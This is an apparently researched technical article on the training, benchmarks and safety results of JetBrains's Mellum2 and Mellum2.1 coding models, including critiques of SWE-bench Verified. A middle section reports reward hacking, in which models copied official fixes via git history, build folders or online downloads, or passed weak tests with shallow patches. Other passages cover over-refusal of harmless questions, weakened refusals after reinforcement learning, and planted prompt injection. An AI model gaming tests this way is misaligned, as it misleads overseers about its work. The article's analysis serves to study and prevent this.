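| GSM-Plus | School mathematics with variations | 73.0 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 77.4 | 78.1 | 91.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 38.9 | 40.9 | 79.8 |
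| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.3 | 75.8 | 83.9 |
| MixEval | General questions | 62.9 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The largest gain, 23 points, was on BFCL v3. In a task of this kind, the model might have to find a flight, book it and then change the date, calling the right function with the right details each time. The reinforcement learning included thousands of similar tasks with office tools, and some of the maths problems also required tool calls. This is the most useful improvement in the table for a model that works inside an agent, because it opens every file and runs every command through a tool call.

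Performance at writing short functions improved much less. Reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points on EvalPlus, so nearly all of the gain over the base model came from fine-tuning.

The 11.8-point gain on AIME corresponds to about seven more correct answers, because the benchmark has only 60 questions, 30 each from the 2025 and 2026 competitions. The GSM-Plus score also rose, by 7.5 points, which makes it more likely that the model really did get better at mathematics.

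General knowledge barely changed and remained the weakest area. On GPQA Diamond, the model scores about half as high as Qwen3.5-9B. Kojic and colleagues attribute the weakness to their choice of training data, which favoured code over encyclopedic text, and consider it acceptable for a coding assistant.

Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than Mellum2 Instruct on nine of the eleven benchmarks, ties on MultiPL-E and scores lower on EvalPlus. On LiveCodeBench, Kojic and colleagues report a score of 42.4 for Ministral-3-14B, from the French company Mistral, and 37.2 for Mellum2 Instruct. These scores contradict their claim that Mellum2 Instruct matches or beats the other models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on that benchmark, apart from the Qwen3.5 models. Mellum2 Instruct does beat Ministral on both tool-use benchmarks.

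Mellum2 Instruct does much worse at competitive programming because it answers directly. The Thinking model, which uses the same network, scores 69.9 on LiveCodeBench, nearly twice the Instruct model's score. Reinforcement learning lowered the Thinking model's score from 75.1, which it had reached after fine-tuning.

JetBrains also ran an internal test in which a judge compared each model's answers with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mellum2 Instruct won 68.1 percent of the comparisons, up from 66.7 percent after fine-tuning, and Qwen3.5-9B won 77.8 percent. Kojic and colleagues describe the prompts as the kind developers write, so these prompts should suit Mellum2 better than general questions do.

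### Harmful requests, harmless requests and false premises

HarmBench sends a model harmful requests, such as asking for help with malware. In JetBrains's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the replies. The score is the percentage it judged harmful, so lower is better.

A model could get a perfect score on HarmBench by refusing everything. XSTest checks for this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, and its score is the percentage that the model answers. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program, but a model might refuse because of the word "kill". *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) included both tests among the five run on 24 models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a safety index that is also based on the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

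BS-Bench tests whether a model detects a false premise. For example, a model asked which version of Python removed the `for` loop should reply that no version did. The score is the percentage of false premises the model detects.

| Model | HarmBench, harmful replies (lower is better) | XSTest, harmless questions answered | BS-Bench, false premises detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum2 Instruct after fine-tuning | 8.4 | 78.3 | 24.0 |
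| Mellum2 Instruct after reinforcement learning | 23.1 | 81.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.3 | 93.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9 | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 91.2 | 22.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.5 | 96.8 | 9.0 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 40.0 | 86.3 | 5.0 |

After fine-tuning, Mellum2 Instruct gave fewer harmful replies than any other model in the table, but it also refused more than a fifth of the harmless questions. Some of its good HarmBench score therefore came from refusing too readily. Reinforcement learning removed most of its HarmBench advantage but hardly reduced the unnecessary refusals.

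The released Mellum2 Instruct model does worse than both Qwen3.5 models and OLMo-3-7B on HarmBench and XSTest. It gives more harmful replies than they do and refuses about twice as many harmless questions or more, so it is less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Kojic and colleagues call its XSTest result the "symmetric counterpart" of its loss on HarmBench, which suggests a trade-off, but a trade-off would have left the model ahead on one of the two tests.

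Its score on false premises matters more for everyday programming. If a user asks an agent to fix a rounding error in `tax.py` but the error is in another file, an overly compliant model may change `tax.py` anyway instead of pointing out the mistake. The same can happen when a large model gives a sub-agent a task based on a wrong guess. Mellum2 Instruct detects 18 percent of false premises, compared with 61 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Kojic and colleagues suspect that their training rewards compliance too much. The score was already low after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning can explain only a small part of the gap.

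JetBrains ran nearly all of these tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. According to the vLLM guide, JetBrains recommends 0.6 for normal use, and at that setting the model sometimes picks less probable tokens. A user who repeats a harmful request may then get a refusal one time and an answer the next, so the published rate is only a rough guide to the model's behaviour in practice.

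### Why reinforcement learning may have weakened the refusals

Kojic and colleagues attribute the loss on HarmBench to the known tendency of "preference-optimization stages" to relax refusals. Preference optimisation trains a model to give the answers that people or other models rate more highly. Mellum2 Instruct did not go through such a stage. Its rewards came mostly from tests, correct answers and format checks, and JetBrains had explicitly rejected a reward model trained on human preferences. The system did include a language model that could grade free-form answers, so JetBrains may have used a little preference optimisation, but every type of task in the description of the training data has a mechanical check.

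The training tasks suggest a more direct cause. None of the six domains covers safety, so a refusal never earned a reward. If the model refused a harmless task, it scored zero, and if any of the other 15 answers to that task passed, training made the refusal less likely. This may have happened fairly often, because the fine-tuned model was quick to refuse and some coding tasks dealt with security. Training also had no penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, so nothing counteracted the loss of refusals.

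This account fits the direction of all three changes in the Instruct model, which gave more harmful replies, answered more harmless questions and challenged fewer false premises. It fits their sizes less well, because harmful replies on HarmBench rose by 14.7 points while answers to harmless questions on XSTest rose by only 2.9. A general shift towards compliance should have had a larger effect on XSTest, where the model had more room to improve. Part of the rise on HarmBench may instead reflect greater skill, since a clumsy attempt at malware may not count as harmful, and a model that carries out instructions better makes fewer clumsy attempts.

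The Thinking model offers a second comparison. JetBrains lists its results in the notes published with the model:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful replies | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| XSTest, harmless questions answered | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| BS-Bench, false premises detected | 14.0 | 15.0 |

Harmful replies became much more common here too, after only 100 steps of reinforcement learning. But the model answered slightly fewer harmless questions, which is not what we would expect if it had become more compliant in general. The loss of refusals to harmful requests is therefore the only change that appears in both models.

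The difference on BS-Bench might have a separate cause. The penalty on reasoning aloud applied only to the Instruct model, and it targeted words such as "actually", which people also use to begin a correction. This could have made the Instruct model less likely to object. But the drop is only six points and could be due to chance.

To find the cause, JetBrains would have to repeat the run with one change, such as adding harmful requests to the tasks and rewarding the model for refusing them, or switching on the drift penalty. Kojic and colleagues report no such experiment, but they list the loss as a problem to fix in future versions.

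JetBrains also released the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which users can choose if they need firmer refusals. JetBrains' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) lists this version as Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct-SFT. It gives harmful replies to 8.4 percent of the HarmBench requests, but it is a much weaker choice for an agent, with a BFCL v3 score of 43.1.

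None of these tests covers a risk specific to agents, which is that they may follow instructions hidden in the files and web pages they read. A stranger could plant a request to send passwords to an outside address, for example. JetBrains used HarmBench to measure what the model writes in reply to harmful requests, so a low score would not show that the model ignores planted instructions.

### Safety results for Mellum2.1

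The June results are a poor guide to the safety of Mellum2.1, because reinforcement learning grew from a short final stage into the main part of training. In the October announcement, JetBrains lists new tasks in mathematics, competitive programming, science, tool use and software engineering (including work in real repositories), but none in safety. If rewards for completing tasks weakened Mellum2 Instruct's refusals, much more training of the same kind could have weakened them further, unless JetBrains took steps to prevent it.

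The performance charts in that announcement cover LiveCodeBench, AIME, GPQA, BFCL, IFEval and SWE-bench Verified, none of which tests refusals or false premises. AlternativeTo's account of the November release mentions only coding, tool use, mathematics and speed. Such gaps are common. Kaiyom and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nothing ensures developers test major models on the same safety benchmarks. A company should run HarmBench and XSTest before offering Mellum2.1 Instruct to the public, and a team that uses it as a sub-agent has good reason to also test how it handles false premises.

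## How Mellum2.1 was trained on real repositories

Mellum2 could write short functions well but was weak at repairing a bug in a large project. Kojic and colleagues proposed a remedy in May 2026, when they listed reinforcement learning on "repository-level software-engineering tasks" first among their next steps. JetBrains spent the summer on this training, which produced Mellum2.1.

Mellum2's training helps explain the weakness. Its fine-tuning data included recorded agent runs in repositories, so the model had imitated this kind of work, but its reinforcement learning used smaller tasks. Each attempt could take at most ten turns and, for the Instruct model, 16,384 tokens in total. At about ten tokens per line, reading four 400-line files would use nearly all of those tokens before the model had changed anything.

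### One task from start to finish

A repository task consists of a project with a known bug, an issue describing the bug, and tests that the model can't see. The training system copies the project into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside it.

Take an invented example, a booking library for hotels with this issue: "A stay from 30 April to 2 May comes out as −28 nights." An attempt might go like this:

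1. The model searches the project for "nights" and finds the file `booking.py`.
2. It opens the file and finds the line `nights = checkout.day - checkin.day`, which subtracts 30 from 2.
3. It runs the project's visible tests. They all pass, because they cover only stays within one month.
4. It changes the line to `nights = (checkout - checkin).days`, which counts the days between the two dates.
5. It runs the example from the issue, gets 2, and ends the attempt.

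The system then runs the hidden tests. One might check the April stay and another might check a stay over New Year, while the rest check that the library's other functions still work. According to AlternativeTo, the model earned a reward only when the hidden tests passed.

This is stricter than the rule JetBrains used in June for its own coding tasks, where the reward was the fraction of tests passed. That rule would work badly here because a model that changes nothing would earn 0.9 if 18 of the 20 hidden tests covered functions that already work.

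A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including its messages, tool calls, edits and results. If JetBrains kept its GRPO rule, the weight update compares several trajectories for the same bug and makes the model's choices in the successful ones more likely. Because the model wrote only part of each trajectory, the update applies to its commands and edits but not to the file contents and test output.

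Each attempt still gets a single reward, although attempts are now much longer. A successful attempt of 40 steps may include ten pointless searches that are rewarded along with the useful steps, and it takes many attempts for the effects of those searches to cancel out.

### Half a million attempts in 10,000 sandboxes

AlternativeTo reports that a single training run collected about half a million trajectories, or attempts at tasks, from 10,000 sandboxes running at the same time. Mellum2 Instruct trained on about two million answers in June, but an attempt at a repository task can involve far more reading, commands and waiting than an answer to a maths problem.

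JetBrains gives a larger figure of millions of sandboxed runs across thousands of environments for the whole summer. The company ran many experiments on training methods and data and kept what worked, so much of that total probably came from those experiments.

Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the project. If a sandbox still contained the corrected `booking.py` from an earlier attempt, the next one would start with the bug already fixed and be rewarded without fixing it. According to JetBrains' page on IdeGYM, an open-source program for managing such environments, each environment needs its own file system, running processes and network to reset fully. The page adds that a single machine can't run hundreds of environments that reset within seconds. JetBrains Research uses IdeGYM, but it isn't clear whether the Mellum2.1 training did.

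SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, describes other difficulties. Starting a sandbox can make an attempt considerably longer. The number of active sandboxes also varies widely as attempts finish or the system cuts them short, and a model may do something unexpected that exhausts a sandbox's memory or other resources.

Such failures can also damage the training. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lists both crashes and cheating as sources of corrupted rewards. A crash after a correct repair can do the same harm as the failed checks that JetBrains's June system retried.

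### Why generation and weight updates run on separate machines

According to AlternativeTo, JetBrains trained Mellum2.1 on two types of Nvidia graphics processor, the H200 and the newer B300, using two open-source Nvidia libraries. NeMo RL runs the training loop, and Megatron-Bridge helps spread the network and its updates across many processors. JetBrains had used both libraries in June, but only on H200s.

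In the June system, a small group of machines updated the weights and a larger group generated the answers, mainly because attempts take very different amounts of time. Suppose 15 attempts at a bug finish within 5 minutes and the last takes 30 because it keeps running a slow test suite. If the same machines did both jobs in turn, most of them would be idle for 25 minutes. With two groups, the generating machines put finished attempts in a buffer and carry on with others, while the training machines take a batch from the buffer, compute an update and send back the new weights.

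Training and generation also use memory differently. AdamW, the optimiser JetBrains used for reinforcement learning in June, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, the averages for 12 billion weights take up about 96 gigabytes, on top of the weights themselves. The machines that generate attempts don't need these averages, so they can use that memory for the keys and values of many attempts at once.

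The disadvantage is that the model may change before a trajectory reaches the training machines, so the update rewards or punishes choices that the current model might not make. Kojic and colleagues limited this delay to two training steps. They also had the generating machines recompute their stored keys and values after every weight update, since the old ones came from the old model. Long repository tasks make the limit harder to keep. A developer can accept older trajectories, discard some, or update the weights less often, but each option has drawbacks.

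JetBrains ran the checks on a third group of machines, so that tests didn't compete with the model for memory or graphics processors. This matters more for repository tasks, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for commands to finish. While one sandbox runs its tests, the model can write the next command for another, so it helps to keep thousands of sandboxes running at once.

Agent programs also make it harder to keep an exact record of what the model wrote. When a conversation gets too long, the program may shorten or reformat it, so the stored text no longer matches the model's original tokens. *LEGO-RL* solves this by recording the model's raw output as the model generates it. In the training run in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a similar training system, only 36 percent of attempts remained one continuous text, and the average attempt was split into 2.41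 training samples.

These details can affect how much a model learns. The *Agent Lightning* team corrected how it calculated advantages for whole attempts, and the reward on validation tasks fell from 35.0 to 33.1 percent. When the team also changed how it scaled the training loss, the reward rose to 38.2 percent.

### Which tasks JetBrains kept

JetBrains filtered every source of tasks before training. It says it removed tasks with broken tests, answers that a program can't verify, or the wrong difficulty.

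A broken test may fail even when the code is correct, for example because it depends on a website that no longer exists, so no attempt can earn a reward. It may also pass while the bug is still there, which rewards every attempt. A simple check catches many of these cases by running the hidden tests on the original project, where at least one should fail, and again with the known repair, where all should pass. Repeating the check helps because some tests pass and fail at random.

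Tasks such as "Make this module easier to read" are a different problem, because no test can settle whether the result is good. Removing them keeps the rewards reliable, but the model then gets no practice at a common kind of work, at least in this part of its training.

Difficulty matters because GRPO learns nothing from a task when all attempts succeed or all fail. If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that 16 independent attempts include at least one success and one failure is

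1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

For a task the model solves half the time, this is almost 100 percent. It falls to 81 percent when the model solves the task one time in ten, 15 percent at one in a hundred, and 1.6 percent at one in a thousand. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 99 times in a hundred is as unproductive as one it solves once in a hundred.

In June, JetBrains discarded such groups during training, after the model had written the answers. With repository tasks, every discarded group wastes 16 complete agent runs, so it makes more sense to remove unsuitable tasks beforehand. But the right difficulty changes as the model improves. By August, some bugs that were impossible at the start of the summer may have become useful exercises, and some that were useful may have become too easy.

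### What the Thinking and Instruct models share

AlternativeTo attributes the improvements in both Mellum2.1 models to the same overhaul of post-training, which centred on repository tasks. It doesn't specify which model or models were trained on the half a million trajectories. The clearest difference between the two is that only the October model writes a reasoning trace.

In June, JetBrains had trained the two variants separately, without sharing weights between their reinforcement learning runs. The Thinking run had fewer steps but used harder mathematics and allowed 40,960 tokens per attempt.

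If JetBrains did the same for Mellum2.1, the Instruct model itself practised repairing repositories. JetBrains could also have started from the finished Thinking model and trained it to answer without a reasoning trace, which would fit the seven-week gap between the releases. AlternativeTo's account is compatible with both. The second route might need far fewer sandbox runs, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the training.

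A model without a reasoning trace is better suited to agent work than to mathematics. In the booking example, a Thinking model might work out in its trace that 2 − 30 gives −28, while the Instruct model can run the line and read the result. It can also try a repair, see a test fail and try another, so tool calls partly replace a reasoning trace. This may be why the Instruct model comes close to the Thinking model on agentic coding but not on competition mathematics, where it usually has nothing to run.

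### Passing the tests without repairing the bug

Suppose the model tries to fix the booking library by adding a line after the faulty one: `if nights < 0: nights += 30`. For the stay in the issue, the patch gives −28 + 30 = 2, which is correct. For a stay from 31 December to 1 January, it gives 0 nights instead of 1, because December has 31 days. If the hidden tests include only the April stay, the patch earns the full reward, and training makes similar patches more likely.

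Hiding the tests helps because the model can't adjust its code to cases it hasn't seen, but it doesn't help when the tests cover too little. Tests also don't usually penalise code that is hard to read, repeats an existing function or changes more than it needs to, so this kind of reinforcement learning does little to discourage these faults.

A model can also pass good tests without working out the fix itself. Developers call this reward hacking, and several teams reported it in 2026. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The model used the command `git show` to find the official fix in the project's history and copied it. Another model found a finished copy of the code in a folder left over from building the software, and a third recovered the code it was supposed to write from a parallel source folder.

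Blocking one way to copy the solution may not be enough. In the *Agent Lightning* run, models searched the Git history, downloaded the original source code from GitHub, fetched it through Python's package installer, or wrote their own Python code to download it. Stronger tests can't detect this copying because the resulting patch is correct.

Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports how often a larger coding model made suspicious attempts at evaluation tasks. Poolside, an AI company that specialises in coding models, used a language model to flag these attempts after each evaluation, and checked its judgments against attempts that people had labelled. Early in post-training, the language model flagged fewer than 2 percent of attempts. The share later rose to over 50 percent on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. Staff reviewed the attempts and found that the coding model was searching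 the internet for the original fix and applying it.

Poolside then added a short instruction to each task not to use solutions found online, and the rate of copying fell below 2 percent again on most benchmarks. Poolside considers copying good in practice, since a programmer would also look for an existing fix. But rewarding it during training teaches the model to find published answers, which is of little use in a company's private code, where no published answer exists. It is even less useful on a machine without internet access, one of the settings for which people choose a small open-weight model.

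Developers have tried several remedies:

- **Removing the answers:** the *Maco-RL* team deleted the revealing Git history, build folders, installed copies of the project and parallel source folders.
- **Protecting the tests:** the same team isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so that a model couldn't earn a reward by editing them.
- **Blocking the network:** Poolside selectively cut off internet access in its training sandboxes.
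- **Training against the habit:** *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training examples made from earlier cases of cheating. The team added these before reinforcement learning, then screened the tasks for loopholes and audited attempts throughout training.

These measures mainly stop a model from finding the answer or changing the test. They would not catch the patch that adds 30 nights, because that requires more thorough tests or a reviewer who reads the code.

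For Mellum2.1, AlternativeTo mentions the hidden tests but none of the other safeguards. Their absence from a short news report is weak evidence that JetBrains didn't use them. Copied fixes affect evaluation as well as training. *Maco-RL* also reports them on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Mellum2.1 Instruct doubled its predecessor's score. Anyone repeating that test should first remove the later Git history and block network access.

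### How the recipe compares with Laguna S 2.1

Poolside released Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026, after training it in a similar way. It is also a mixture-of-experts model for coding agents, but it has about ten times as many parameters as Mellum2.1 and uses about three times as many for each token.

| | Mellum2.1 | Laguna S 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | 12 billion and 2.5 billion | 118 billion and 8 billion |
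| Sources of training tasks | Open datasets and JetBrains's own tasks | Open-source repositories, Poolside's own tasks and purchased ones |
| Published scale | Thousands of environments, millions of sandboxed runs | 409,000 environments, 168,000 of them for standard software engineering |
| Reasoning | Separate Instruct and Thinking models | One model with reasoning switched on or off |

The two companies' environment counts may not be comparable. Poolside's total includes tasks that don't involve an agent, and JetBrains could be counting a repository with many bugs as one environment.

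Poolside gives more detail about where its tasks came from. In the largest group of software-engineering tasks, about 38,000 from 17,000 repositories, Poolside's model has to reproduce real commits. In the next largest, it has to reproduce merged pull requests, which are changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. In the rest, it repairs deliberately inserted bugs or rebuilds deleted files until the tests pass. Poolside also trained the model to install everything a repository needs and get its test suite running, which agents often have to do before they can start on a bug.

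Like JetBrains, Poolside avoided tasks that were too easy, and it used reinforcement learning only on those the model couldn't yet solve reliably. It also gave each attempt more time, turns and tokens than before. The new Laguna model keeps working when only some of the tests pass, while earlier ones would stop, and Poolside thinks the higher limits are probably one reason.

Poolside had Laguna S 2.1 attempt the same tasks in several agent programs so that it wouldn't depend on one program's tools. This worked only partly, and the model still sometimes makes mistakes when another program's tools differ only slightly from Poolside's own. It may use the format it learned on the first call and correct itself only after an error. A sub-agent is especially likely to have this problem, because developers may connect it to many different programs.

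Laguna's two modes use the same weights, so comparing them also shows how much a reasoning trace can add. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repository issues in several programming languages, reasoning raised the score from about 71 to 79 percent and the average output from 23,000 to 101,000 tokens. On DeepSWE, which has longer and harder tasks, it raised the score from 16.5 to 40.4 percent. Running code and reading the results therefore didn't replace reasoning on the hardest tasks. If Mellum2.1 behaves similarly, JetBrains is right to recommend the Instruct model for small fixes, but a long repair may still need the Thinking model or a larger one.

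## Benchmark results against the predecessor and rival models

Mellum2.1 Instruct solves twice as many SWE-bench Verified issues as Mellum2 Instruct, but fewer than Qwen3.5-9B. Its ranking on other kinds of work varies in the comparisons AlternativeTo reports from the November release.

| Kind of work | Compared with | Result for Mellum2.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Repository issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Mellum2 Instruct | Twice the score |
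| Repository issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen3.5-9B | Lower |
| Agentic coding | Mellum2.1 Thinking | Nearly as good |
| Code generation | Its peer group | Best |
| Multi-step tool use | Qwen3.5-9B | About equal |
| LiveCodeBench and AIME | Mellum2.1 Thinking | Lower |

In October, JetBrains compared the Thinking model with Mellum2, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google. The Thinking model's largest gain over Mellum2 was in agentic coding, and it also improved in competitive programming, mathematics, tool calling and general knowledge.

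### How SWE-bench Verified works

Researchers at Princeton University and their colleagues published the original SWE-bench in 2023. They searched twelve popular Python projects for merged pull requests that had resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests on the code from before and after each change and kept the issue only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 issues.

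Many of the coding issues in SWE-bench turned out to be unfair. Some descriptions were too vague to act on, and some tests demanded details that the issue didn't mention. In 2024, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the issues. The review ruled out 68 percent of them, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

As in Mellum2.1's training tasks, the model gets the issue and the unrepaired project, and its patch is scored by hidden tests. Some of these tests failed until the developers made their own repair, and the rest passed before it and should still pass. The patch has to pass every test in both groups, so one that fixes the bug but breaks an unrelated function gets no credit.

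The reviewers estimated that about nine in ten of the repairs would take an experienced programmer less than an hour, and nearly four in ten less than 15 minutes. That makes the benchmark a reasonable match for the "small fixes" on JetBrains's list of jobs, but it's less informative about the other two, running commands and answering questions about code.

### How the agent program changes a score

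A SWE-bench score depends on the agent program as well as the model. In its 2024 announcement of the Verified set, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's scores on a smaller version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7 percent with an early program, which only retrieved files for the model, to 28.3 percent with a later one.

The tools explain part of this. Suppose an editing tool replaces a passage only if the model quotes the old lines exactly. A small model that gets one space wrong receives an error and has to try again, though a more forgiving tool would have accepted the same edit. The step limit matters too, since a model that takes 25 steps to find the faulty line has only five left to fix it if the limit is 30.

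Scores also depend on the number of attempts. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving an issue has a 76 percent chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁴), so a program that can pick out a successful attempt and submit only that one will score much higher. In May 2025, Anthropic reported 72.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 with one attempt per issue, and 80.2 percent when it ran several in parallel and another model picked the best. Averaging makes a score steadier without raising it. Poolside averages three or four attempts per task for Laguna S 2.1 and publishes the trajectories, so anyone can see how the model arrived at each result. For most of the rival models in its tables, however, it uses the highest score it can find from the developer, the benchmark's creators or an independent tester, so two scores in the same row may come from quite different agent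 programs.

JetBrains avoided this problem in October by running all four models in the same evaluation setup. But Laguna's trouble with unfamiliar tools suggests that even a shared setup can favour a model trained with similar tools.

Equal scores can also hide differences between models. JetBrains' *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026) looks "beyond the resolve rate", the share of tasks solved. It starts with two models that solve the same number of tasks in the same agent. They might solve different issues, or one might change three lines where the other rewrites a file.

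### How many more issues the model solves

How reliable the doubling is depends on how many issues the earlier model solved. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* issues, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which it would differ on another set of the same number of similar issues. For a model that solves 100 of 500 issues, it is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, which is 9 issues. For a model that solves 200, it is 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.8 points.

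The following table does this for four possible starting scores. The last column gives an approximate 95 percent range for the true ratio between the two models.

| Mellum2 Instruct, issues solved | Mellum2.1 Instruct, issues solved | Gain (points) | Standard error of the gain (points) | Range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.7 |
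| 100 | 200 | 20 | 2.8 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| 150 | 300 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

In every row, the gain is at least three times its standard error, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The factor of two is less certain, particularly if both scores are low. The calculation also somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because it treats the two models as if they had been tested on different issues. Both were tested on the same 500, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected both scores.

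If two models each solve around 40 percent of the issues, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points, or 30 issues, could be chance. Instruct, which is said to do "nearly as well" as the Thinking model, could therefore be slightly worse or just as good.

### Code generation and tool use

Mellum2.1 Instruct's lead in code generation builds on a strength of its predecessor. In June, Mellum2 Instruct was ahead of Qwen3.5-9B on EvalPlus and level with it on MultiPL-E. Both tests require writing short functions, which is close to what JetBrains had been training models to do since the first Mellum. If the November peer group is the same as October's, Mellum2.1 Instruct is also ahead of Gemma 4 E4B.

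Parity in multi-step tool use is the more valuable result for a sub-agent, because a wrong detail in one call can spoil every later call. In June, Mellum2 Instruct trailed Qwen3.5-9B by 4 points on BFCL v3 and by 16 on the broader BFCL v4. Catching up would be a modest improvement on v3 but a large one on v4.

Mellum2.1 Instruct equals Qwen3.5-9B at calling tools and beats it at writing functions, but it repairs fewer bugs. To repair a bug, a model also has to work out from a user's complaint which of several hundred files is responsible, and how the code there is supposed to behave. General knowledge probably helps with this, and it was Mellum2's weakest area.

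Qwen3.5-9B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and in June JetBrains compared its Instruct model with Qwen3.5-9B running without one. That is a fair test of two fast models, but Qwen3.5-9B users can also turn on reasoning for a difficult bug, while Mellum2.1 users have to load a second model to do so.

### Why the Thinking model leads on contest problems

In June, the Thinking model already scored nearly twice as high as the Instruct model on LiveCodeBench. The gap on AIME was smaller, with VibeCodeHQ, a programming blog, reporting 58.4 for Thinking and 41.7 for Instruct. Because the test had only 60 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, which makes the result much less certain than the one on LiveCodeBench.

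Written reasoning helps here because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, one pass through its 28 layers. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Consider the last three digits of 7²⁰²⁶:

1. 7⁴ is 2,401, which ends in 401.
2. Multiplying 401 by itself repeatedly, and keeping only the last three digits each time, shows that 7²⁰ ends in 001.
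3. The last three digits therefore repeat every 20 powers, and 2,026 is 101 × 20 + 6.
4. 7⁶ is 117,649, so the answer is 649.

Each line depends on the one before, and nothing outside the model would reveal a mistake in the second line. A Thinking model has room to redo that line before it answers. The Instruct model can also write out some working, but its training discouraged long reasoning.

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests, where the hard part is often choosing the right method before writing any code. Suppose the task is to take a list of 200,000 numbers and count the pairs whose sum is divisible by 60. The obvious program compares every number with every other, which takes about 20 billion checks and exceeds the time limit. A fast program counts how many numbers leave each remainder when divided by 60, then matches remainder 20 with remainder 40, and so on.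 A model that answers directly may have written half of the slow program before anything it has written shows that the method is too slow. The benchmark scores the submitted program without first showing the model a failed test.

In a repository, the model can run the tests and correct its mistakes, but only those that a command can expose. If no visible test covers the bug and the model doesn't write one, it gets no warning and submits the faulty patch.

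### What critics say about SWE-bench Verified

All 500 issues and the developers' fixes were public on GitHub long before models such as Mellum2 trained on code from there. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) tested whether models could name the file containing a bug from the issue description alone. The best model was right up to 76 percent of the time, while the best result on projects outside the benchmark was 53 percent. Models can legitimately infer some of the answers from the description, but the gap suggests that they also remembered the projects.

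OpenAI went further in February 2026 and stopped reporting its own models' scores on the benchmark. It found that, for some issues, leading models from several companies could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task. Mellum2 may have a similar advantage. Its pre-training data included permissively licensed public repositories, and Django, the source of many of the issues, has such a licence. Unless JetBrains removed Django from the data, Mellum2 was probably trained on the fixed versions of many of the files involved.

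The tests are also flawed. OpenAI audited 138 issues that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found that at least 59 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 issues, or 16 percent of the benchmark. One test from the code checker Pylint imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never names, so a model can pass only by guessing or remembering the name. Other tests are too lenient. In a 2025 paper on the tool UTBoost, Yu and colleagues generated more tests and found 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks' own tests had accepted. The corrections affected about a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

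The range of projects is also narrow, since all twelve are written in Python and 231 of the 500 issues come from Django. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on a large Kotlin or Java codebase, which many of JetBrains's customers have.

### Comparing two versions of one model

These faults matter less in a comparison of Mellum2 and Mellum2.1. Both Instruct models come from the same pre-trained network, so they had the same opportunity to memorise Django. Faulty tests also affect both. If they made 82 of the 500 issues impossible for either model, scores of 100 and 200 would really be out of 418, but the second would still be twice the first.

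The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka makes a similar point about North Mini Code, a coding model from the Canadian company Cohere. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench v2, a test of command-line work, and by 3.0 points on SWE-bench. Raschka considers these before-and-after figures more informative about the reinforcement learning than Cohere's table of rival models, because they come from one training setup. JetBrains, however, changed its data and methods together, so the comparison between the two Mellum versions measures only the combined effect of the post-training changes.

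North Mini Code also made fewer malformed tool calls after reinforcement learning, and some of Mellum2.1's gain may come from the same change. A model that could already find bugs but kept getting the edit command wrong would score higher once it learned the command, even if it got no better at finding bugs. Users benefit either way, as long as their agent program has similar tools.

Two possible distortions could inflate Mellum2.1's gain over Mellum2. The new reinforcement learning tasks may have included issues from the benchmark's twelve projects, giving Mellum2.1 practice that Mellum2 never had. Mellum2.1 may also have learned to look for the answer in the Git history if its training rewarded copied fixes, as it did for other developers' models. Searching its trajectories for commands such as `git log` and `git show` would help to establish whether it did so.

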